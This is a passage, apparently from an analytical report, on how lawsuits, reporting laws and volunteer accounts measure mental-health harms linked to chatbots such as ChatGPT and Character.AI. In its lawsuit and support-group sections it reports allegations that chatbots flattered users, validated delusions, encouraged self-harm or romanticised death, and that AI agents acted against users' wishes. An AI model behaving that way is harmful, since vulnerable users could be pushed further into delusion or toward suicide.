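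Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the court filings, in which the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions both causes in its headline. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story, mentions only the suits. The filing is evidence that the company expected the suits to be expensive, which they could be even if the allegations were false. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company, so it may delay or prevent the release of further evidence.

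Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content while the conversations continued. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides cite the same chat log, and both counts could be correct.

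In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy placed the Raines' suit and 11 others against OpenAI in one proceeding (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). He found the suits complex enough for one judge to manage together, but that finding is not evidence for or against the claims. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

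OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, so if OpenAI is right, the families would have to prove that the company was careless. Either way, they would have to prove that ChatGPT caused the injury. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

What the company knew also matters. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause a separate suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal reports that the judge reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company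 knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. His decision was procedural and did not decide the question of cause.

### Why the number of suits is not a rate

Dividing the 33 coordinated suits by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives one suit per 36 million users. This figure is useless as a rate of harm, because most people who believe that a chatbot harmed them never sue, and some who do sue may be wrong about the cause. In the records of a single medical centre, the Vanderbilt researchers found 28 patients whose psychosis they believed chatbot use had worsened.

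Lawyers decide which claims become suits. In cases like these they usually work for a share of any award, so they have reason to prefer cases with severe injuries, damning chat logs and a defendant that can pay. The plaintiffs' petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order, describes eight early cases, five of them involving deaths. The lawyers say they are investigating "dozens" of other potential claimants, so the number of suits depends partly on how many of those investigations have finished.

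All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025, the month of the overly flattering update. We would expect this pattern if the update was dangerous, but also if lawyers looked for clients whose experience fitted a known fault, since a defect the company has admitted is easier to prove.

Publicity brings more claims, and lawyers often file them in batches. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven of the eight suits on 6 November 2025, ten days after OpenAI published its figures on users in distress. The monthly count of suits therefore jumped that November, but the injuries had happened earlier and at different times. Eric Goldman, a law professor, predicted in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the Garcia ruling would "induce more plaintiff lawyers to bring more cases". He also warned that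 early victories could give plaintiffs false hope. Between February and December 2026, the number of coordinated suits rose by 175%, while the number of ChatGPT users rose by about a third. The difference could reflect greater danger, but it could equally reflect publicity and the time lawyers need to prepare a case.

Whether a family sues can depend on whom they meet. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports that his family waited three months for information from local investigators before his father contacted American lawyers. His father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated cases, but that is little evidence of how often such deaths occur there.

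The Habib case also shows that a number in a complaint can sound more informative than it is. Mathias's father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had been discussing a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and both words are central to ancient Greek ethics, so they would probably come up often in a harmless conversation too. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT romanticised death and carried on after Mathias told it he was suicidal. The full log could confirm or refute this.

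Complaints are also unreliable as medical data. The plaintiffs' petition attributes each of the five deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", so a researcher could not tell which of the five people had been deluded. It gives one man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, also appears in press accounts and published reviews as the Ontario man who believed he had invented a mathematical formula, so someone who added up the cases from all three sources would count him several times.

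A complaint does not become better evidence by appearing in an official setting. When Garcia (2025) testified to a US Senate committee, she cited her own complaint as an exhibit. A later report that cites both the hearing and the suit therefore has one source for her allegations, not two.

Cases also drop out before trial, and not at random. Lawsuits against social media companies are further along, and judges in them schedule *bellwethers*, test trials that help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* reports that a 15-year-old withdrew one of three such cases, which were among more than 3,300 similar suits in California. In another, Meta settled during jury selection, leaving only Snap to face trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.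 If defendants settle the claims they fear most, the verdicts will come disproportionately from weaker ones. The number of suits is also a poor measure of harm. More people have used social media than ChatGPT, and for longer, and lawyers have had years to find clients, so 100 times as many suits as in the ChatGPT proceeding does not mean 100 times the harm.

### What only a suit can bring to light

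A court can order a company to hand over records it would never publish. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs. Researchers who rely on volunteers rarely see the conversations of people who don't want to share them.

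Discovery can also give plaintiffs access to the company's own data. In their petition, the plaintiffs expect it to involve terabytes of electronic records and testimony from numerous OpenAI employees. Lawyers could ask for figures that OpenAI has not published, such as the error rates of its detection software and separate rates for heavy users.

State investigators have similar powers before they sue. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on user engagement, sycophancy, minors and health data, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

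Litigation has already made one denominator public, the number of Character.AI accounts in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice to the bankruptcy court in which a coalition of state attorneys general, citing Kentucky's suit against the company, said its own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts. If every account belonged to a different person and their suicide rate matched the American average in 2021, about 3,100 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the app were harmless. The true expected number is probably much lower, because many users are teenagers and some people have several accounts. Still, a handful of deaths among that many users can't show that their suicide rate is higher than expected.

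Much of what discovery produces stays secret. Judges often issue protective orders that stop lawyers from sharing a company's documents, and a settlement can end a case before the documents come out in court. Those that do become public are also selected, since a plaintiff's lawyer will quote the most worried email among thousands. An employee's worry is evidence that the company knew of a possible danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger was real.

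### From group risk to one person

Even if discovery or research eventually produces a reliable relative risk, a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused one plaintiff's illness. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

Some courts get from the group to the person with a formula called the *probability of causation*. If RR is the relative risk, users have RR cases for every one that would have occurred anyway, so the extra cases are RR − 1. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives:

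probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The table applies this to the invented group of 100,000 users, in which 20 would have had a first psychosis without the chatbot.

| Relative risk | Cases among users | Extra cases | Probability of causation | Result on statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% | All 30 lose |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% | All 40 narrowly lose |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 67% | All 60 win |

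If the relative risk is 1.5, the chatbot caused a third of the cases, but every claimant who relies on statistics alone loses. With 100 million users at the same risk, the chatbot would cause 10,000 cases a year, and its maker would still win every such lawsuit. If the relative risk is 3, the maker pays all 60 claimants, although 20 of them would have fallen ill anyway.

Paying each claimant in proportion to the probability that the product caused their injury would avoid both results. With a relative risk of 1.5, thirty people would each receive a third of a full award, and the company would pay for ten injuries in total. A British compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer similarly makes part payments, starting at a probability of 20%. American courts rarely do this for injuries like those in the chatbot suits.

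The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins criticized the formula because it counts only extra cases, although an exposure can also make an illness start earlier than it otherwise would have. Suppose the chatbot caused 10 extra cases and also made 10 of the other 20 people ill several months early. There would still be 30 cases that year instead of the expected 20, so the relative risk would still be 1.5. But the chatbot would have contributed to 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%.

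Benefits can hide harm in the same way. If the chatbot kept five of the expected 20 people well and made 15 others ill, there would again be 30 cases, and the chatbot would have caused half of them. The formula therefore gives a minimum, provided the comparison between users and non-users is fair. The true probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, and we can't narrow that range by counting cases unless we know how the illness develops.

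This objection applies strongly to psychosis, which often develops over months in people already predisposed to it. A relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that a chatbot probably played no part in a plaintiff's illness. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and a range that starts at 33% doesn't meet it.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose four of the twenty expected cases come from a small group with a strong family history of psychosis, and the chatbot multiplies their risk by 3.5 but has no effect on anyone else. There would be 14 cases in that group and 16 among the others, for a total of 30. The probability of causation would be 71% for a claimant with the family history and zero for one without it. A defence lawyer would point to the family history as another explanation for the illness, but in this example it strengthens the claim against the chatbot.

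The law does not require a plaintiff to have been healthy. Under a long-standing rule, a person who injures someone unusually fragile is responsible for the full injury, and someone who worsens an existing illness is responsible for the worsening. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. His diagnosis doesn't defeat the claim, but a jury would have to judge how ill he would have been without the chatbot.

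### Could a chat log supply the missing evidence?

A chat log can show a court, as it can a clinician, what the chatbot said and when, but it is evidence of cause only to the extent that what it shows is more common in caused cases than in coincidental ones. In the earlier example of thirty cases, ten were caused by the chatbot and twenty were coincidental. If 95% of the logs in the first group and 90% in the second contained a reply that endorsed the delusion, a plaintiff with such a log would have a 35% chance of being among the ten, up from 33% without it. The reply might horrify a jury, but it would be weak evidence of cause because it would be almost as common in the coincidental cases.

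Suppose the chatbot raised the central delusional idea before the user did in 60% of the caused cases but only 20% of the coincidental ones. Logs would show this in six of the ten caused cases and four of the twenty coincidental ones. A plaintiff with such a log would have a 60% chance of being among the caused cases and should win. At a relative risk of 1.5, a feature of the log has to be more than twice as common in caused cases as in coincidental ones to raise the probability that the chatbot caused a plaintiff's case above 50%.

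These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones directly because real cases can't be sorted into the two groups. Researchers could get closer by comparing the logs of people who became ill with those of similar heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots had introduced strange ideas equally often to the ill and the well, finding this in a log would not help show that the chatbot caused the illness. If it were much more common among those who fell ill, it would have its own relative risk, which might exceed 2 even though the relative risk for all users did not. Early illness could still explain part of the difference, since a user who is becoming unwell may draw stranger replies from the chatbot.

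Without such a comparison, an expert has to rely on judgment about the order of events. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if the log showed a well-rested user with no symptoms adopting an idea from the chatbot. If the delusion had already formed when the log began, that would favour the company, at least against the claim that the chatbot started the illness. Some logs, like Ms. A's, fit neither pattern clearly.

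A suit over a suicide can rest on a narrower claim than that a chatbot made the person suicidal. It can be enough for the family to show that the person would have survived if particular replies shortly before the death had been different. Four of the early suits against OpenAI accuse it of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A chat log can be strong evidence of whether a reply was encouraging. It is harder to judge whether the person would have survived that night with a better reply, and relative risks for a year of chatbot use would help little with that.

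### The suits over Bendectin

Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, went on sale in the United States in 1956. As many as 33 million women may have taken it worldwide. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect whatever their mothers take, so roughly a million of these pregnancies would have ended with one even if the drug were harmless. Parents began to sue the maker, Merrell, in the 1970s. Press coverage brought in more families, and claims eventually reached about 2,000. Merrell stopped selling the drug in 1983, citing the cost of the litigation.

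By the time one of the lawsuits reached the Supreme Court, more than 30 published studies had covered over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. A pooled analysis in 1994 estimated the relative risk at 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. After the drug left the American market, birth defects did not become rarer, but more women were hospitalized for severe nausea. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same two ingredients again under a new name.

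A few juries nevertheless found for the families, but judges overturned their verdicts. Jurors saw an injured child, a mother who had taken the pill early in pregnancy, and experts who blamed the pill. They did not hear from the thousands of mothers who had taken it and had healthy babies, or from mothers who had not taken it but whose babies had the same defects.

In the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two boys born with limb defects blamed the drug Bendectin. Their experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, Bendectin's chemical similarity to harmful drugs, and unpublished reanalyses of earlier data. The Court told federal judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before a jury hears it. Judges could ask, for example, whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often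 the method goes wrong, and how widely scientists accept it. The Court did not rule on whether Bendectin was dangerous. In 1995, the lower court that reconsidered the case said the families needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and ruled against them because they had none.

Experts in a chatbot case would have a similar mix of evidence. They could cite case reports, experiments on flattery, and tests in which models endorse delusions, but no relative risk for psychosis or suicide. But dozens of studies had looked for harm from Bendectin and found none, while nobody has done a comparable study of chatbots. Some judges accept expert opinion when population studies are missing or too small. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use Bradford Hill's considerations to argue that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia.

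The coordinated ChatGPT suits are in California's state courts, which don't follow *Daubert*, but a 2012 ruling by the state's supreme court gives their judges a similar duty. Experts on both sides can therefore expect to defend their methods before any trial.

### What DuPont's files led to

A suit in West Virginia had the opposite outcome. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying, sued the chemical company DuPont over waste from a nearby landfill. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 100,000 pages of company files about PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. DuPont's researchers had known since the 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals, and by 1984 the company had found it in local tap water but had not told residents.

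The files were strong evidence of what DuPont knew, but they could not show how many residents PFOA had made ill. A later class-action settlement made it possible to find out. DuPont paid $70 million, which the residents' lawyers used to survey the health of about 69,000 people and test their blood. Both sides also agreed to let three independent epidemiologists decide which diseases PFOA probably caused. By 2012 the panel had examined more than 50 conditions and found a probable link between PFOA and six of them, including kidney and testicular cancer.

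DuPont had promised not to dispute general causation for any disease on the panel's list, and residents gave up claims for other diseases. Each plaintiff still had to prove specific causation. In 2017 DuPont and a spin-off company paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 suits.

Tennant's dead cattle were as emotive as many of the stories in the Bendectin suits, but nobody could tell from such stories which chemical was dangerous. Studies of large groups showed that. The PFOA settlement funded such a study and bound both sides to its result before anyone knew it. A settlement between OpenAI and the families could fund a similar study on the same terms, using the company's logs as a record of exposure and linking them to medical records with users' consent.

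### State suits that need no injured user

Nine states have sued OpenAI on grounds that largely avoid the question of individual cause. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge in the October suits is deception. The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise.

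Consumer-protection laws often let a state win such a case without proving that anyone was injured. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for instance, applies whether or not the deception misled or damaged anyone. A state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI's public statements contradicted its internal test results. That would establish that the company had made deceptive statements, but not whether ChatGPT had made any consumers psychotic.

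The eight October suits share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in them, so they are not eight independent investigations. They also cover much more than mental health, including bad tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Someone who cites "nine state lawsuits" as evidence of psychiatric harm would be counting many claims about other matters.

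A large user base makes the rate of injury look small, but in these cases it can also increase the penalty. State laws often set a fine for each violation, so the total grows with the number of users if a court counts every misled customer as a violation. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress could also help the states. They would need to know only what the company knew about those users when it described the product as safe, not how many of them ChatGPT had made ill.

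## Which harms must be reported today, and to whom?

Lawsuits reveal records about the people who sue, often long after the injury. A reporting law requires companies to send information to a public body routinely, whether or not anyone sues. The table lists the main reporting duties in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Must it include the number of users? | Is it public? |
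|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the manufacturer | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | No | Yes, in a searchable database |
| British device rules | Manufacturers, to the medicines and devices regulator | A serious incident, such as a death | Not in each report | In less detail than in the US |
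| California's SB 243, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Nothing: the report is yearly | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of the most powerful general models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | No | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | No | No duty to publish |

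None of these duties would produce a yearly count of chatbot users who became psychotic or died, alongside the total number of users. The device rules are the best designed to collect individual cases, but they apply to very few chatbots.

### Why device rules miss ChatGPT

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. British law uses a similar test. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so both sets of rules largely don't apply to it, even when someone regularly uses it as a therapist. They would apply to an app that had the same conversations but was offered as a treatment for depression.

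The American threshold for reporting is low. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device "may have caused or contributed to". If ChatGPT were a medical device, Ms. A's psychosis would probably qualify, because the chatbot was a "possible" cause on the Naranjo scale. Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. In Britain they can use the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

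A company can often learn what happened to a customer only from a hospital. These rules do not require any hospital to tell OpenAI that a patient arrived deluded after a week of talking to ChatGPT.

Even for covered products, the FDA warns that the more than two million reports it receives each year can't establish the incidence, prevalence or cause of an event. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody records how often people use each device. Manufacturers also frequently miss the 30-day reporting deadline, according to a study of some 4.4 million reports described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

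A regulator could require chatbot companies to estimate how many people use their products, so that reported harms can be compared with the number of users. European law already requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices to make such estimates periodically.

### What the FDA's advisers said

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none used generative AI for mental health. The committee therefore considered a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot for adults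 with major depression.

Members wanted clinicians and patients to have clear ways to report adverse events once such a product was in use. They also wanted someone to watch for overuse and for a decline in the chatbot's performance as its model changed.

Several members of the public challenged the line between medical devices and other chatbots. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research centre NCHR, argued that the line is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, disagreed, arguing that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products. The committee asked for more precise definitions of therapy and wellness.

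In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and how to divide that monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

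Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November. The committee's proposed reporting system still has nothing to cover. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on a wellness app's website, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices on 29 September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

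### What California will count

California's law on companion chatbots does not depend on a medical purpose. From 1 July 2027, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to send the Office of Suicide Prevention three things each year:

- the number of times in the previous calendar year that the operator showed a notice referring a user to a crisis service
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation
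- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions with the user

The office must post data from the reports on its website, and the first reports should cover 2026. A report may include "only" the listed information, so the official form can't have fields for the number of users, deaths or hospital admissions. The reports don't cover psychosis, so the Ontario man's three weeks of delusion would not add to the count unless he had also mentioned suicide or self-harm.

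The number of referrals measures what the company did, so it is a poor guide to how many people came to harm. Suppose two chatbots each receive 10,000 messages from suicidal users. One detects 90% of them and shows 9,000 notices, while the other detects 30% and shows 3,000. The second looks safer in the published data because it missed more messages. One person who mentions suicide in ten conversations may also account for ten notices. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the report doesn't include the error rates needed to check those methods.

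The law is also unclear about which chatbots it covers. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over repeated conversations. ChatGPT can arguably do both. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products like Replika, which their makers market as companions. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers.

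An earlier version of the bill required regular audits by independent third parties, according to another California Legislature analysis. The final law does not require them. The analysis lists an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet among the bill's opponents. Common Sense Media and two other groups withdrew their support in the last days of the session, and a news story carried by ArcaMax reports that the reporting provision, which takes effect in July 2027, was a particular concern.

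### Other states and Washington

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, reports that 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. It found that most of the roughly 100 bills introduced had similar provisions, including requirements for operators to report, such as annually on safety measures and adverse incidents. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modelled proposals on California's SB 243. The study does not identify which enacted laws kept a reporting duty, so we can't assume that all 16 states now collect reports of harm. Any state that copied California's wording would also have left out the denominator.

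JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further. Companies would tell two state health agencies about adverse incidents, including inappropriate replies to people in crisis and the circumstances in which the chatbot referred someone for help. They would also report yearly on users' complaints. The state would collect data on mental health crises linked to digital harms from its community services boards, which provide public mental health care. These data would be especially useful because the boards could report patients the company had never heard about. Virginia has not adopted these proposals, and JCOTS acknowledges that the state has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

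Congress has not passed a chatbot law. JCOTS summarises four federal bills. None of the summaries mentions a duty to report injuries, although one bill would order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots used as companions. Such an inquiry can uncover internal data, but it doesn't create a continuing record of cases.

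### Two duties in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the existing reporting duty that best fits ChatGPT. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. Their providers must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, adds deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these as 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. For a death, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to require a report.

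The reports should be much more informative than a count of referrals. A provider must describe the harm, the events that led to it and the evidence that its model was involved. It must later analyse the root cause, including what the user typed and what the model replied, and add any related patterns or near misses it has found. The summary by act legal does not list the number of users among the required items, and it mentions no duty to publish the reports. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the AI Office has received many reports of psychosis or none.

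Article 73 is narrower and covers only high-risk systems, as European Commission (2025) draft guidance confirms. These include AI used in areas like hiring, credit and policing, and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not on the list. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems for the listed uses that are already on sale by December 2027 will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them.

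The duties that did begin in August 2026 mainly concern transparency, such as labelling AI-generated content, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, which is broad enough to include a suicide after months of conversation. However, the European Union's *Article 73* (2024) makes reporting depend on whether the provider finds a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Doctors can rarely judge this from a single case of psychosis. A company could read Ms. A's chat log and reasonably conclude that lack of sleep and a stimulant were more likely causes. The American wording, "may have caused or contributed", would give it less room to leave such a case unreported.

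Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will normally send these reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Medical devices are an exception, so a therapy chatbot sold as a device would still come under national authorities.

### The 185 accounts from a support group

With so few official channels, much of the available information comes from people who volunteer it. The Human Line Project, the Canadian support group, asks people on its website to describe harm they link to a chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses the group received between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 accounts, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from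 relatives, partners, friends or others.

Two clinicians read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the 185 people (55%) had delusions, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those cases, the account described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital, and four had died by suicide. All four deaths were in second-hand accounts, so a form open only to users would have missed them.

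First-hand and second-hand accounts described quite different problems:

| Feature mentioned | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
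| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |

People with delusions often don't recognise them as delusions, which may explain why relatives reported a loss of insight more often. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may write about more severe or conspicuous cases. The two groups' hospital figures are almost the same, which is some evidence against a large difference in severity, though the groups were describing different people.

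Some of the gaps probably come from the questions. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated, so it is not surprising that most mentioned it. The form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% is the share of relatives who brought one up unprompted.

That omission matters for the dispute over whether chatbots make healthy people ill. Of all the accounts, 45% suggested a first episode of mental illness, and most of those were second-hand. But more than half of the people who wrote about themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and many of the people whose relatives wrote may have had one too. The clinicians also agreed poorly on whether an account described a first episode. Their kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.35, compared with 0.52 for delusions and 0.74 for hospital admission.

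The dates are hard to interpret as well. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that this followed the overly flattering GPT-4o update and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory, but that growing use could also explain it. The form also opened in August 2025, and people may be most likely to report harm from the last few months.

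Morrin and colleagues present the accounts as a preliminary signal, not as evidence of prevalence or cause. The people chose to take part because they believed a chatbot had caused harm. They wrote from memory, and nobody checked their accounts against medical records. Accounts may omit outcomes that occurred, so the 4% of people who reported recovering can't be treated as a recovery rate. The head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, but the clinicians who coded the accounts worked independently of the group. Two other co-authors receive OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

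### When a database counts news stories

Other unofficial collections start from press coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and sorts them into incidents and hazards. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* records the Danish search of psychiatric records as a single incident.

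That study found possible harm in 38 of almost 54,000 patients. It and a news story about one user's breakdown would each count as one incident. The total number of entries would therefore not measure how many patients or injuries there were, and it could double in a year just because journalists had written about twice as many events.

The entry also presents as fact harm that the Danish researchers reported only as possible. According to its AI-generated explanation, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", and the study is evidence of harm that has already happened. The monitor labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but someone who downloads the entries to count them could easily overlook both notices. The database is still useful for finding cases to investigate.

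### The doctors' requests and the objections to reporting

In 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to three groups of lawmakers in Congress. Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the AMA's own account, lists what it asked for. The AMA wanted chatbots to be required to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help, and to be barred from diagnosing or treating mental illness. It also wanted federal agencies to develop rules based on risk. The list does not include mandatory reporting of adverse events.

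The AMA wants companies to limit how long they keep sensitive information and to give users a meaningful way to delete their conversations. These protections are reasonable, since many people treat such chats as private, but they would make reports harder to investigate. A company that learns of a death months later can't analyse a log that has been deleted. The European code requires providers to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, but that doesn't help if the conversation was deleted before anyone knew of the incident.

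Privacy is a much weaker objection to reporting totals. SB 243 bars operators from including anything that identifies a user, and adding the number of users to a yearly count would not reveal anything about an individual user.

Businesses also worry about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. That warning concerns medical devices, whose makers may have to run clinical studies. It applies less to a yearly report like California's, which consists of one number and two sets of protocols.

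Another objection is that companies would report too much. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning covers 1.2 million users, and one report a week for each would come to about 62 million a year, some 30 times as many as the FDA receives for all medical devices. Limiting the duty to deaths would greatly reduce the number, but most of the reported deaths could still be coincidental, since we would expect about 81,000 suicides a year among 900 million users even if chatbots caused none. If companies reported only the deaths they thought their product had probably caused, there would be far fewer reports, but the companies would decide which deaths the regulator hears about.

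## How would a surveillance system for chatbot harms work?

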